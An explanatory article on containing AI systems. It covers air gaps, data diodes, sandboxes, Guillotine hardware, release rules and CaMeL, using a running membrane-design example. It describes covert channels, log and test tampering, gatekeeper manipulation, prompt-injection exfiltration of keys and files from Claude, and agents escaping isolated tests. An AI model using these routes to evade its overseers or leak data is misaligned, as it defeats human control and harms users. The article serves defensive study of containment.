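# Containing an AI system and releasing only specified outputs

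## What it means to isolate an AI system and release only some of its outputs

Containment, or boxing, is the practice of running an AI system so that it can affect the outside world only through channels its operators have chosen. A channel is any path by which information crosses between the system and the outside world, such as a network cable, a printed page, or a person reading a screen. The boundary is the line between the system and everything else, together with the hardware and software that enforce it. The operators want to release some of what the system produces, perhaps a proof or an engineering design, and nothing else. Bloom and Multicore's *AI Boxing (Containment)*, a reference entry on an AI alignment forum, divides the problem into two questions: whether the operators can stop the system from acting on the world, and whether they can stop it from persuading them to let it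 out.

How hard it is to isolate an AI system depends on the kind of system. An oracle is an AI system that acts only by answering questions. An agent takes a series of actions, usually through software tools, to reach a goal. For example, it might run a program, read the result, edit a file, and then choose its next step. An oracle needs one channel for the question and one for the answer. An agent may need a channel for every tool it uses outside the boundary, and each channel is a possible way out. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* rates oracles as strictly safer than general AI systems but not particularly safe, because the people who read the answers can still fall for a trap or come to depend on the machine. A system can also work as an agent inside the boundary, using simulators and compilers, while appearing to be an oracle to everyone outside.

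Suppose an engineering firm asks a sealed AI system to design a better desalination membrane, the thin sheet that lets water through and holds back salt. The system has a library of chemistry papers, simulation software and as much computing time as the firm will pay for, but it may release only one design file of 1 megabyte a week. A gatekeeper, a person outside the system who reads its outputs or can widen its access, checks each file against a release rule, the stated condition an output must meet before it may leave. The rule might be that the file gives only a polymer, a thickness, a pore size and the manufacturing steps. A workshop then makes a sheet from the file and pumps salt water through it.

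A one-megabyte file holds 8 million bits, or about a million characters of plain text, which is roughly two novels. If the recipe for a membrane fills a few pages, the file has room for much more. Even a file with nothing superfluous reflects many small choices, any of which the system could have made differently without spoiling the membrane.

### Three aims under one word

People use the word "isolated" for arrangements with quite different purposes. One is to protect the world from the system. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), who wrote guidelines for software to contain intelligent programs, list the threats as information leakage, social engineering (manipulating people into giving access) and cyberattack from within the container. For the membrane firm, this means guarding against a system that gets into the company network, a gatekeeper who gives in to a clever argument, and a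 design that does something nobody asked for.

Another purpose of isolation is to stop outsiders from stealing the trained model or the membrane designs that the firm has not yet patented. The firm would want this protection even if the system were harmless.

Isolation also helps keep tests valid. A test score is informative only if the system did the task researchers think it did. If the system can open a file containing the answers or alter the program that grades its work, researchers can't trust the score, even if nothing has escaped. *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016) warns that testing a system of human-level intelligence or above may itself be unsafe, and that such a system may have incentives to tamper with its test environment. In 2026, several AI agents reached the internet from tests their operators had meant to isolate, so the isolation failed both to protect the outside world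 and to keep the tests valid.

A barrier that suits one purpose can be useless or even harmful for another. Security that keeps thieves out does not stop a gatekeeper from releasing a dangerous design the system produced. Secrecy can keep outside inspectors from seeing the logs they need to judge whether the system is dangerous. A test of how an agent behaves on the open internet becomes less realistic with each connection the operators cut. So readers learn little from an announcement that a system ran "in isolation" unless they also know whom the operators wanted to keep away from what.

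### What "one-way" can mean

Engineers can build a link that carries data in only one direction. Such a link can protect secrets by letting data in but not out, while researchers studying a possibly dangerous AI system would want it to carry data only outward. The philosopher David Chalmers described the second arrangement in a talk reported in the blog post *the leakproof singularity* (2009). In his proposal, researchers would create AI inside simulated worlds and watch what happened there, but the AIs could not discern how the watchers reacted. According to the post, AIs that could see those reactions could learn to manipulate the people outside into letting them out.

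The condition about reactions requires much more than a one-way cable. Suppose the membrane firm installs a link that can physically carry data only outward. The system releases a file, the workshop makes the sheet, and a test in salt water shows that water flows through it a third more slowly than the design predicted. An engineer then types this result into the system with a request for a better version, using the same input channel as the original request. The link has carried data only outward, but the system now has information that depends on what it released.

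A weekly exchange gives the system about fifty rounds a year. In each round, it can change something in the design and learn what the workshop could build, what the gatekeeper queried, and what went through without comment. Withholding the measurements doesn't fully solve this, because a firm that asks in the second week for a cheaper version of the same membrane has revealed that the first one probably worked.

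The arrangement is strictly one-way only if nothing the system receives depends on anything it has sent. The firm could ensure this by making one request, taking the file and never using the system again. But most engineering is revision, so the firm would lose much of what it built the system for. In practice, the firm has to decide how much feedback to allow and in what form.

### The confinement problem

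The problem of isolating a program and controlling what it releases is older than any AI system that would need containing. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who gives private data to a program that somebody else owns, which Lampson calls the service. The service can harm the customer in two ways. It may do the job badly, in which case the customer at least has the wrong outputs as evidence, or it may pass the data to its owner, which the customer will generally not notice. Lampson saw no general technical solution to bad work short of certifying the program. He called the problem of preventing the leak the "confinement problem".

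Lampson lists several ways a service can leak data to its owner. It can store the data until the owner next calls it, write the data to a file the owner can open, or send the owner a message. It can also encode the data in the bill, since the owner has to get a copy. A strict format for bills cuts this leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but eliminating it takes far more drastic measures. Finally, the service can vary how heavily it loads the machine, and another program running at the same time can detect the pattern in the machine's performance. This last path is a covert channel, one that carries information although nobody built it to do so. It is noisy and may be very slow, but Lampson points out that a suitable code will still get the message through reliably as long as the service has some effect on the machine's performance, however small.

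The simplest solution would be to forbid the confined program to call any other program, a rule Lampson calls "total isolation". He rejects it as impractical because even routine operating system services can leak information. He proposes instead that every program the confined program calls must be either trusted or confined too, and that the customer must determine everything the confined program feeds into the remaining channels. For instance, the customer calculates the bill in advance from a published formula, and the operating system slows the program down or adds dummy disk traffic until its load matches the specification. Where this is too burdensome, the customer can accept some leakage and limit its rate. Lampson also admits that there is probably no rigorous way to find every channel in even a moderately complex system.

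All of this carries over to AI, with one large change. Lampson wants to stop a program from transmitting to anyone *except* its caller, who may receive anything. With a contained AI system, the caller is one of the people at risk. The firm receives the membrane file through an approved channel, so the design inside it can do harm even when all of Lampson's rules hold. Bad work, which he set aside, becomes a central worry again. His consolation is also weaker, because a wrong output is useful to the customer as evidence only if he spots the fault before he builds the design.

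### Dangerous things behind a wall

K. Eric Drexler's idea of containment came from nanotechnology. His *Engines of Creation* (1986) imagined assemblers, tiny machines that could build things, including more assemblers. It also described a sealed laboratory where researchers could use assemblers to build anything, even something deliberately dangerous, but only information could leave. A later account on the website of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, explains why the wall would hold. A device a thousandth of a millimetre across would face a wall one centimetre thick, ten thousand times its own width, and a spark of static electricity could burn it up. A researcher in Texas could remotely run experiments in a laboratory in Maine. Outside the sealed laboratories, manufacturers could build only products that had passed a regulator's inspection.

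Two features of this scheme matter for AI. First, containment is separate from approval. The wall makes experiments safe, and inspectors decide afterwards what may be released. Second, the laboratory has separate obligations to keep its customers' work confidential and to assure regulators that nothing but information leaves. If a thief copies a customer's design, the laboratory has failed to meet the first obligation but still meets the second, because only information was taken.

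In *Engines of Creation 2.0*, Drexler (2006) later concluded that there was no need to build tiny self-replicating machines, since desktop factories would be simpler and more efficient. The idea of a wall that keeps matter in and lets information out survived. This rule works well for self-copying machines but poorly for an AI system, because the system's outputs are information, whether a membrane design or a plea to be let out.

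In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) calls confining superhuman machines "intrinsically impractical", though he reports Drexler's view that rules or physical confinement would let people use their results safely. Vinge compares such a machine to a person locked in a house, with limited data access to masters who think a million times more slowly. Within a few years of their own time, he argues, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would happen to set them free. A year for the prisoner is about half a minute for the masters. At that rate, the week between two membrane files would give the system about 19,000 years to think.

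That is a good argument against relying on delay, but it has gaps as an argument against confinement in general. Vinge assumes that the prisoner wants to leave and that its masters act on what it tells them, and he does not consider how much advice would have to get through. A prisoner who has 19,000 years but can send only a single yes or no is in a different position from one who can send 8 million bits.

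### Leakproof, and therefore useless

Chalmers's talk had recommended simulated worlds with no way out, no input from outside, and slow progress. When he published the argument in 2010, he raised the main objection himself, writing that a truly leakproof system is impossible or at any rate pointless. To be useful or interesting, the system must have some effect on people outside. At the very least they have to observe it, which lets information out. Those same people can give the system more access, and what they learn from it may persuade them to do so. Letting information in is also a problem. A system that has read human texts can model its readers, and even the design of its simulated world may hold clues about the designers. Chalmers thought that a superintelligence that wanted to escape almost certainly would. He still favoured virtual worlds for earlier and weaker systems, as safer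 than giving them bodies, with the barriers removed in stages if the systems proved benign.

The first half of the objection, that a box which releases nothing is pointless, is close to a truism and applies to any system, however intelligent. The second half, that a leakproof box is impossible for a superintelligence, is weaker. It rests partly on a guess about how well such a system could predict and influence its readers, which Chalmers supports with reasoning but very little evidence. The first half rules out only a box that releases nothing. A system that may only report whether a given number is prime releases one bit per question and has some use. The membrane firm needs more than that, because a chemist can't make a sheet from one bit of information.

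Those who took up the idea mostly made weaker claims for it. In *Leakproofing the singularity*, Yampolskiy (2011) formally defined Chalmers's ideal and proposed a protocol that "might delay" the harm while people enjoyed the benefits. In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) treated restricted environments as one kind of capability control, which limits what a system can do rather than shaping what it aims at. He reported general agreement that capability control is temporary at best.

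*Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (Alfonseca et al., 2021) argues that total containment is impossible in principle. The paper assumes a superintelligence that includes every program a universal Turing machine (an idealised general-purpose computer) can run, with inputs that may be as complex as the state of the world. It reasons that strict containment would require simulating such a program, which is theoretically impossible. This is a serious objection to anyone who hopes to predict everything a system will do. It has less force against the membrane firm, which can limit the system to one file a week and discard any file it cannot verify, without simulating the system. The firm still needs its isolation to hold and its check to be sound, and theorems about computability don't settle whether it has achieved either.

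Besides building the wall, the firm must decide whether to release only the recipe or also the system's explanation of why it works, which the gatekeeper will want to read. It must also decide how much may leave and whether there is a good reason for the 1-megabyte limit. Someone has to check the file, and that person quite possibly knows less about membranes than the system does. Whoever can change the rule is as much a part of the containment as the wall, because a manager may ask for two files instead of one in the tenth week, when a competitor's plant is already running.

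## Air gaps, hypervisors, sandboxes and one-way links

The membrane firm's limit of one file a week is useless if the system can send information out another way. Engineers can choose from several barriers and usually nest them. From the outside in, these are an air gap, a one-way network link, a virtual machine, a process sandbox and a list of permitted destinations. Each blocks some channels and depends on hardware, software or staff that the firm has to trust.

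### Air gaps

An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a machine and other machines. If the firm keeps its system on computers in a locked room, with no cable to the outside and no wireless hardware, nobody can attack the system over the internet and it can't send anything out that way. Someone has to carry the weekly file out on a drive, so the firm has to trust that person and everyone else who brings equipment into the room. *The AGI Containment Problem* describes two less obvious weaknesses. Developers may break the air gap by connecting something to get round a technical problem, and computers give off radio signals, which a program could shape by adjusting its calculations. Shielding against these signals exists, but mainly in military installations.

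The drawbacks of an air gap are mostly inconveniences. Someone has to carry in every software update and new chemistry paper by hand, and outside specialists cannot log in to help.

Babcock and colleagues point out that an air gap does not stop a system from falsifying test results, interfering with the monitoring or altering the hardware so that its changes outlast the test. For example, the system could rewrite the log that the gatekeeper reads before approving a file. The gatekeeper would then be relying on a record that the system wrote, even though nothing had crossed the gap.

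### One-way links and the Pump

A data diode is the hardware that enforces a one-way link. It is commonly an optical fibre with a light source at one end and only a detector at the other, so no software fault can reverse the flow of data. The security manual of GCSB, New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, notes that incoming and outgoing data therefore need separate paths. A site with a diode in each direction has a two-way connection, although it can apply different checks to each path.

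The German company secunet sells a diode that moves data from an open network into a secret one at up to 1 gigabit a second. If the membrane firm installed one that fast facing outward, a 1-megabyte file would take 8 milliseconds to send, and the link could carry about 75 terabytes a week, some 75 million times the firm's allowance. A diode controls only the direction of the data, so the firm would need another device to count and inspect the bytes. Forcepoint, another vendor, compares a diode to an airport exit, where people leave without inspection, and a content-checking "guard" to the security desk. The distinction is sound, although Forcepoint has an interest in recommending both devices.

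Diodes also cause problems for ordinary network software. When one computer sends another a file, it splits the file into packets, and the receiver acknowledges the packets that arrive. If no acknowledgement comes, the sender tries again. If acknowledgements come slowly, the sender slows down to avoid overrunning the receiver's memory. A diode blocks all acknowledgements. The sender can send each packet several times or add redundant data, but it has no way to confirm that the file arrived.

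Designers who need reliable delivery therefore let acknowledgements back through, which opens a covert channel. Even if every acknowledgement is identical, the receiver can signal by choosing when to send it. If a prompt reply stands for 0 and a late one for 1, the receiver can leak up to a thousand bits by acknowledging a thousand messages, enough for three 256-bit encryption keys.

*A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication* (Kang and Moskowitz, 1993) describes a way to limit this. The device, known as the NRL Pump after the US Naval Research Laboratory, sits between a low-security sender and a high-security receiver. It stores messages in a buffer and acknowledges them in place of the receiver. The Pump times each acknowledgement using a moving average of how quickly the receiver has recently accepted messages, with random variation added, so the receiver no longer controls when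 any single acknowledgement goes out. The receiver can still shift the average by slowing down for a long stretch, but this passes far less information, and the random variation obscures it.

*The Pump*, a later history of the project by Kang, Moskowitz and Chincheck, describes the aim as minimising the covert channel without harming performance or reliability. To close the channel completely, the Pump would have to ignore the receiver's speed. The buffer would then overflow whenever the receiver fell behind, unless the sender always ran slowly enough for the worst case.

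The membrane firm could use a Pump on the link that brings chemistry papers in, because the AI system is the receiver there and could otherwise send out unapproved information through the timing of its acknowledgements. On the outgoing link, acknowledgements would travel inwards, and the system would learn from them when its file had arrived. The firm can do without those acknowledgements by sending the file repeatedly, since sending the same megabyte a hundred times takes less than a second.

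### Virtual machines and process sandboxes

A hypervisor is software that divides one physical computer into virtual machines, each with its own operating system. A program that takes complete control of its virtual machine still has to break through the hypervisor to reach the host computer's files and hardware. The firm has to trust the hypervisor and the processor that the host and its virtual machines share. A process sandbox is lighter because the program runs under the host's own operating system, which denies it access to most files, devices and network connections. The firm then has to trust the host's kernel, the core of the operating system, because a program that takes over the kernel controls everything on the machine.

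Hypervisors and sandboxes both have a history of flaws. Babcock and colleagues searched a public vulnerability database for their 2017 guidelines and found that every major virtualisation and sandboxing product they looked at had had critical vulnerabilities within the previous two years. They also worried about graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computation, because their driver software is complicated and needs deep access to the hardware.

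GPUs are still hard to use in a strongly isolated sandbox. *Isolation Levels* documents the platform on which METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, runs its tests. The "strict" level strips programs of special privileges and puts a hardened layer between the sandbox and the host's kernel. None of the hardened layers can pass a GPU through, so any part of a test that needs one must run in an ordinary container, which shares the host's kernel. Isolation can also slow the work down. One virtual machine setup records every program before letting it start. A loop that launched programs one after another managed about 35 a second there, compared with about 410 in a setup where programs didn't have to wait. Losing the GPUs would be a bigger problem for the membrane firm than this delay, which would hardly affect its few long simulations.

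A sandbox's protection also depends on which parts of the AI system run inside it. In *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the model runs outside the sandbox. The testing software runs each command the model requests inside the sandbox, so the sandbox confines the model's actions, but operators must also trust the testing software. UK AISI says that agents may in future try to attack that software from inside the sandbox. Its protocol rates isolation separately for the tools a model may use, protection of the host and network access.

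Some popular agents lack even basic privilege separation. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examined four open-source agents that run on users' own machines. In all four, the code that controls file access had the same privileges as the code that processes incoming text, so an attacker who subverts the text-processing code could also bypass the file restrictions. Operating systems have long avoided this by keeping access control in the kernel, out of reach of ordinary programs.

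### Permitted destinations

An agent that needs the network can be restricted to a list of permitted destinations. A filter checks egress, the traffic leaving the contained system, and blocks anything addressed elsewhere. METR's strict level starts with an empty list and accepts only exact host names. A correct list adds little burden, but a missing entry makes a task fail, which gives people a reason to keep adding entries.

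The filter works regardless of why the system sends something. In a controlled exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into giving the company's AI model, Claude, instructions that included sending secret access keys to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published that May, defences that look for suspicious behaviour had nothing to detect, because the request came from a legitimate user. Only limits on which files Claude could access and where it could send data would have stopped it.

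But data can also leak through a permitted destination. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, needs access to Anthropic's servers to function. An outside security report showed that hidden instructions in a user's file could make Claude upload the user's other files to an attacker's account on those servers. The filter allowed the upload because the address was on the allowlist. Anthropic concluded that an allowlist entry is better understood as a "capability grant", because it permits every function available at that address. The company fixed the problem by also checking that each request carried the credential of the user's own session.

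The membrane firm would have the same problem if it let its system search an online chemistry database. If the database accepts comments or uploads, the system can leave a message there. Even if it accepts neither, the database's owner can read the system's search queries.

Some traffic bypasses the filter because several AI companies run web search and code execution for their models on their own servers. METR warns that a sandbox's network rules don't govern these tools, so switching one on amounts to granting network access. When METR's platform blocks a request to use one of these tools, the error message doesn't name the setting that would allow it, because the model being tested may read the message.

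### What a container has to do

*The AGI Containment Problem* sets six requirements for a container:

1. It has no unintended channels, including subtle ones such as deleted files that remain readable on a disk.
2. The system has no direct control over its logs or over what a programmer sees when inspecting it.
3. Automatic checks, or tripwires, can halt the system, which can neither remove them nor study them in detail.
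4. The same inputs produce the same behaviour when researchers run a test again.
5. The hardware returns to a clean state after each test.
6. Experiments running side by side can't signal to one another.

Much of this list is meant to help researchers trust what they observe. Repeatability, for example, would let the membrane firm rerun a suspicious week and check whether it produces the same file. Repeatability is hard to achieve with large models because parallel arithmetic on GPUs often gives slightly different results each time. In 2016 no available software met all six requirements, though the paper argued that developers could build a container mostly from existing techniques.

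Babcock and colleagues also sorted containment by how much it burdens developers. Light containment, such as firewalls and virtual machines, is about as much trouble as using a software library. Medium containment, such as specialised hardware, requires noticeable compromises. Heavy containment severely limits the system's usefulness, for instance by allowing it only a few yes-or-no answers. They expected developers in a race to reject heavy containment because it would put them behind. They also worried that researchers would find a container usable until they hit a limitation, then break something essential to get round it.

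They addressed flawed components by combining barriers of different kinds, with alarms that go off when a system breaks through an inner one. The benefit depends on the barriers failing independently. If a system has a 1 in 100 chance of getting through each of three independent barriers, it has a 1 in a million chance of getting through them all. But if one administrator password opens all three, the chance is at least that of stealing the password. Developers may also switch off an alarm that keeps going off without cause.

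### Guillotine

An ordinary hypervisor shares processor cores with the programs it confines, so a program can sometimes work out what the hypervisor is doing from traces left in the shared circuitry. *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes new hardware to prevent this. The AI model and the controlling software would run on separate cores, with no wiring from the model's cores to the control cores' memory. A control core could pause a model core, read and change its memory, run it one instruction at a time or cut its power. It could also stop the model from creating new executable code, as a guard against self-improvement.

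To use a disk, a network or a GPU, the model would write a request into a small area of memory shared with a control core. The control core would examine the request and carry it out if it looked reasonable. All the model's inputs and outputs would therefore pass through software that can log them. This software has to read whatever the model writes, so an error in it could let the model escape. Mickens and colleagues therefore want a formal proof that the software is correct.

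They also describe six levels of isolation. In "standard" operation the model works normally under these controls, and "probation" adds restrictions or extra logging. "Severed" cuts off all inputs and outputs but leaves the model's cores running for inspection. "Offline" turns off the power and physically disconnects the cables. "Decapitation" damages the cables so that someone has to replace them, and "immolation" destroys the whole installation by fire, flooding or other means.

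Seven administrators would control the isolation level, with five votes needed to loosen it and three to tighten it. A model would have to manipulate five of them either to gain more freedom or to prevent a shutdown. The control software could tighten isolation by itself but never loosen it. If the regular signals between the control cores and the administrators' console stopped, the system would go offline.

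These rules put safety ahead of keeping the service running. A broken connection to the console would shut down a well-behaved model, and under the current voting rule, three administrators could have a data centre destroyed. A more serious gap is that the design depends on a detector to decide whether a model is misbehaving, but treats that detector as a "black box" for others to supply. If the detector can't recognise a harmful membrane design, Guillotine will log the file and release it. The proposal also needs new processors and laws requiring their use, and it includes no prototype or measurements.

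### Describing and grading a sandbox

With so many possible arrangements, the word "sandbox" conveys little by itself. Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, define it as a controlled environment for testing AI systems, with means to isolate them, monitor them, intervene and keep evidence. They write it as

S = (U, E, B, C, M, I, A, R).

For the membrane firm, U is the AI system under test and E is its modelled environment of simulated polymers and salt water. B is the boundary. C is the range of inputs the firm can vary, including deliberate faults. M is the monitoring, and I is the means of intervening, such as a stop switch. A is the archive of logs, software versions and settings. R is the residual risk, meaning whatever the firm has left untested or uncontrolled. If the firm has a strong boundary but no archive, it can't show afterwards that the system attempted nothing.

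Singh and colleagues list six kinds of assumption behind any claim about the real world based on a sandbox result. They concern how faithful the simulation is, which situations the tests covered, what the monitors could detect, how well containment limited harm, whether the results carry over, and who reviews the evidence. A claim can be no stronger than the weakest evidence it needs. For example, chlorinated water degrades many desalination membranes, so if the simulation leaves out chlorine, a good result is weak evidence about a plant that uses it, even if the isolation was perfect. This rule helps reviewers, but someone still has to judge which evidence a claim needs.

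*Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, published in March 2026, provides a scale for rating the barrier itself. It divides a sandbox into seven layers and scores the strength of each from 0 to 4: compute isolation, resource limits, files, network, credentials, control over actions, and logging. *The AI escape is a red herring*, a TechRadar opinion piece by the head of the software vendor Coder, explains the scores. The table below applies them to the membrane firm's network.

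| Score | What enforces the limit | The membrane firm's network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | The system has open internet access |
| 1 | The program's own cooperation | Settings direct traffic to a filter, but the system can ignore them |
| 2 | Software that the program can't bypass from inside, though an operator can change it | All traffic must pass a filter that staff can reconfigure |
| 3 | The kernel, irreversibly once applied | The kernel refuses connections until the program ends |
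| 4 | The absence of the resource | The sandbox has no network device |

The taxonomy counts data theft as addressed only if files, network and credentials all score at least 2. When an operator combines several products, each layer takes the highest score among them. This can overstate the protection, because the strongest product may not cover every path. On METR's platform, for example, a test that needs a GPU can run partly in an ordinary container and partly behind a hardened barrier, and the higher score would describe only the hardened part.

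Most of the 26 product scores published so far are based on documentation rather than hands-on testing. The TechRadar piece also notes that the scale has no layer for what happens after containment fails, and that products get credit for keeping logs regardless of how quickly an alarm reaches a person.

### Three arrangements in use

Anthropic contains Claude in three ways, depending on the product. In the claude.ai chat service, Claude runs all code in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers, and the container's files disappear after the session. Because the code never runs on the user's computer, it can't damage that computer, but it also can't work on the files stored there.

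Claude Code, a programming tool, runs on the user's computer. At first it asked permission before changing a file, running a command or using the network. Within weeks, users were paying less attention to what they approved. Anthropic then added a process sandbox, and permission requests fell by 84%. In the sandbox, Claude can read files and write inside the project folder, but it has no network access by default.

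Anthropic put Cowork in a virtual machine because some of its users may not be able to judge a technical command. The virtual machine can access only the folders the user selects, and the user's passwords and keys stay outside it. Anthropic generally advises matching the strength of isolation to the user's ability to supervise. An accountant, for example, needs a boundary that doesn't depend on them approving commands, because they may not recognize a dangerous one as a programmer often can.

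In this last design, the whole agent originally ran inside the virtual machine, so Cowork stopped working when the machine failed to start. To keep Cowork usable when this happens, Anthropic moved the part that directs the agent outside the virtual machine but still runs code inside it. Anthropic says the effect on security was minimal because the virtual machine still limits which files and networks the code can reach. That is reasonable for the code, but the part that directs the agent is now outside the strongest barrier.

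Anthropic reports that the standard hypervisors and kernel restrictions held in all three products, and that the failures occurred in parts the company had built itself, such as Cowork's network filter. This is a good reason to prefer widely tested components, but it is weaker evidence that a hypervisor would hold against an AI system that spent weeks looking for a flaw in it.

The virtual machine that contained Claude in Cowork also hid Claude's activity from the security software that companies often install to monitor programs for signs of an attack. The software could detect only one opaque program, and some of Anthropic's customers asked why it couldn't monitor what happened inside. Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve activity logs afterwards, but admits that this is not the same as live monitoring.

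The membrane firm would face the same choice. A monitor inside the virtual machine can see what the system is doing, but the system may be able to tamper with it. A monitor outside is harder to tamper with but sees only what crosses the boundary. Guillotine's control cores would avoid this trade-off by reading the model's memory from outside, if someone knew what to look for.

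## Rules and proofs about what may cross the boundary

The membrane firm can close every path out of its system except the one that carries the weekly file. It then needs a rule for what may be sent along that path, and some assurance that its software follows the rule even in cases nobody thought to test. Computer scientists have worked out precise rules for this, mostly to protect secrets, and have recently begun applying them to AI agents.

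### Noninterference

The strictest rule is that nothing the contained system does affects what people outside can see. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, defined this rule mathematically and called it noninterference. They model a computer as a machine with several users, each of which may be a person or a program. Users issue commands that change the machine's state, and each user sees an output that depends on that state.

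Let w be a sequence of commands, each tagged with the user who issued it, and let out(w, u) be what user u sees once the machine has carried out w. For a group of users G, let p(w) be the same sequence with all of G's commands deleted. G does not interfere with a second group, H, if

out(w, u) = out(p(w), u)

for every sequence w and every user u in H. Whatever G does, the members of H see exactly what they would have seen if G had done nothing.

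Suppose G contains only the AI system and H contains the firm's engineers. An engineer asks for a membrane, the system runs simulations and saves a design, and the engineer opens the output folder. The engineer finds a file there after the full sequence of commands, but finds the folder empty if the system's commands are deleted. The two sides of the equation therefore differ, so the arrangement violates noninterference, as it would even if the file contained only the word "no". If a system satisfied the equation, the engineers could not tell whether the firm had unplugged it. Chalmers's objection that a leakproof system is pointless follows directly from the definition.

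According to SRI, the research institute where Goguen and Meseguer worked, noninterference has been a successful formal basis for military systems that hold data at several levels of secrecy. The rule suits those systems because people cleared for secret data can do useful work among themselves, whereas a contained AI system has nobody inside the boundary who could use its work.

The firm can still apply noninterference to part of what the system does, because Goguen and Meseguer allow the rule to cover only some commands. The firm could exempt a single command, "submit this design", and require that none of the system's other commands affect the engineers. This would rule out signals in file names, error messages and anything else included as output in the formal model of the system. It would rule out signals in timing only if that model included timing.

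The narrower rule can hold because the text of the design is part of the "submit" command. If someone deletes all the simulations from the sequence but keeps that command, the same file still arrives. For the same reason, the rule doesn't restrict what the file contains. It holds whether the file is a good recipe, a poisonous one or a letter asking the gatekeeper for internet access.

### Release rules

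The firm therefore needs a release rule for the one command it has exempted. *Declassification*, Sabelfeld and Sands's survey of proposed security definitions, classifies such rules by what information is released, who releases it, where in the system this happens, and when. For example, a payroll database that publishes only the average salary limits what is released, while a seller who hands over information only after payment arrives limits when it is released.

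A rule that answers only one of these questions can fail completely. Suppose a shop may record at most four digits of a customer's credit card number for each purchase. The rule limits what the shop releases but does not specify who chooses the digits. An attacker who can choose them can request four new digits with each purchase and have all sixteen after four purchases.

The membrane firm's rule specifies what may be released (the polymer, thickness, pore size and manufacturing steps), who releases it (the gatekeeper), where (through one export program) and when (once a week, after the checks have finished). If the rule didn't specify where, the same information could leave in a crash report that a maintenance contractor takes away. If it didn't specify who, the system might run the export program itself.

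"What" is harder to pin down than it looks. Sabelfeld and Sands describe an approach that starts from what an observer may be unable to tell apart. Someone who may learn only whether a secret number is odd or even must not be able to distinguish 4 from 6. So a program releases no more than that if it gives the same visible result for any two secrets that are both odd or both even. In general, one sorts the possible secrets into groups, and requires that

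if m and n are in the same group, then s(m) = s(n),

where s(m) is what the observer sees when the secret is m. If all the secrets are in one group, the observer learns nothing, and the condition becomes noninterference.

For the membrane, this means that any two runs of the system that reach the same four values must produce the same file, byte for byte, whatever else differs in the system's memory. If the system lays out the file itself, it will probably fail this test, because it can vary the spacing, the order of the fields or the wording. The firm could instead have its own small program read the four values and write a new file in a fixed layout, so that only the values can carry a message.

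A rule about what may leave can also permit far more than its author intended. Sabelfeld and Sands discuss a definition called delimited release, in which a programmer marks the expressions that a program may reveal. Suppose the programmer marks a hash of a password, which is a value computed from the password that nobody can feasibly reverse. If no other password has the same hash, the definition lets the program reveal the password too, because an observer could in principle work it out from the hash, and the definition sets no limit on how long that may take. Similarly, if the firm approved a compressed "appendix" from which someone could reconstruct the system's entire working notes, it would in effect be approving the release of the notes.

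The survey also proposes principles that any definition of safe release should satisfy. Non-occlusion requires that a permitted release not hide other leaks, so the gatekeeper's approval of a file does not also permit information to leak through the file's arrival time. Monotonicity of release requires that adding permissions never turn a secure program into an insecure one. This is logically reasonable, but it also means that a firm can make any system "secure" by permitting enough releases, so a certificate that a system obeys its release rule offers little reassurance if the rule permits too much.

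### When the untrusted party writes the file

The credit card attack works because the attacker influences the release. In 2001 Steve Zdancewic and Andrew Myers proposed a condition called robust declassification, which excludes such attacks. A release mechanism is robust if, compared with a passive attacker who only watches, an active attacker who can also manipulate the system learns no more about the secrets. A shop that always records the last four digits meets the condition, since an attacker can't make it reveal any others.

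The condition fits a bank or a shop, where the secrets come from someone trustworthy and an attacker is trying to get them. The party that the membrane firm distrusts, however, is inside the boundary and writes the content the firm wants to release. That party is meant to influence what leaves, so the firm can't forbid this influence without returning to noninterference.

The firm can require that the system have no influence over how the content is checked and released, including what the check looks for, who carries it out, and whether a second file may leave in the same week. Suppose the system writes in a comment field that its polymer is exempt from the solvent test, and the checking program reads the comment and skips the test. The system has changed how the firm applies the rule about what may leave, without changing the rule itself. The firm could prevent this by having the checking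 program ignore everything except the four values and take its list of exemptions from a file that the system can't write to.

Computer security also has a counterpart to declassification called endorsement, which means accepting data from an untrusted source as trustworthy. When the gatekeeper approves a membrane design, she decides both that outsiders may have the information (declassification) and that the workshop can rely on it (endorsement). The endorsement matters more for a firm worried about what its system might design. A patent lawyer could probably handle the declassification in an afternoon, but the endorsement requires somebody to know whether the membrane is safe.

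### Labels in CaMeL and FIDES

Two recent agent systems enforce release rules by attaching labels to data. Both address prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in text that an AI agent will read. For example, an agent summarising a user's email might read a message with instructions to forward the whole mailbox to a stranger.

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) divides the agent between two language models. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), a paper that extends the design, a planning model receives only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and extracts values from it, such as a date or an address, but cannot send instructions to the planning model. An interpreter runs the plan and tags every value with its sources and permitted readers. Before each use of a tool, a policy allows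 or denies the request based on the tool, the inputs and their tags.

The tags are necessary because keeping the planner away from untrusted text protects only the plan. If the plan is to send a report to the address given in last week's minutes, an attacker who has altered the minutes can redirect the report without changing the plan. With tags, the policy can block sending the report to anyone who isn't permitted to read it.

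According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the prompt injections in AgentDojo, a benchmark of office and banking tasks, while keeping "comparable" task performance. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) is more critical of CaMeL's guarantee. Even a restricted Python has features that make programs hard to analyse in advance, such as the ability to change course when an error occurs. If a secret value determines whether an error occurs, what the program does next reveals something about the secret, even though the program hasn't sent a tagged value anywhere.

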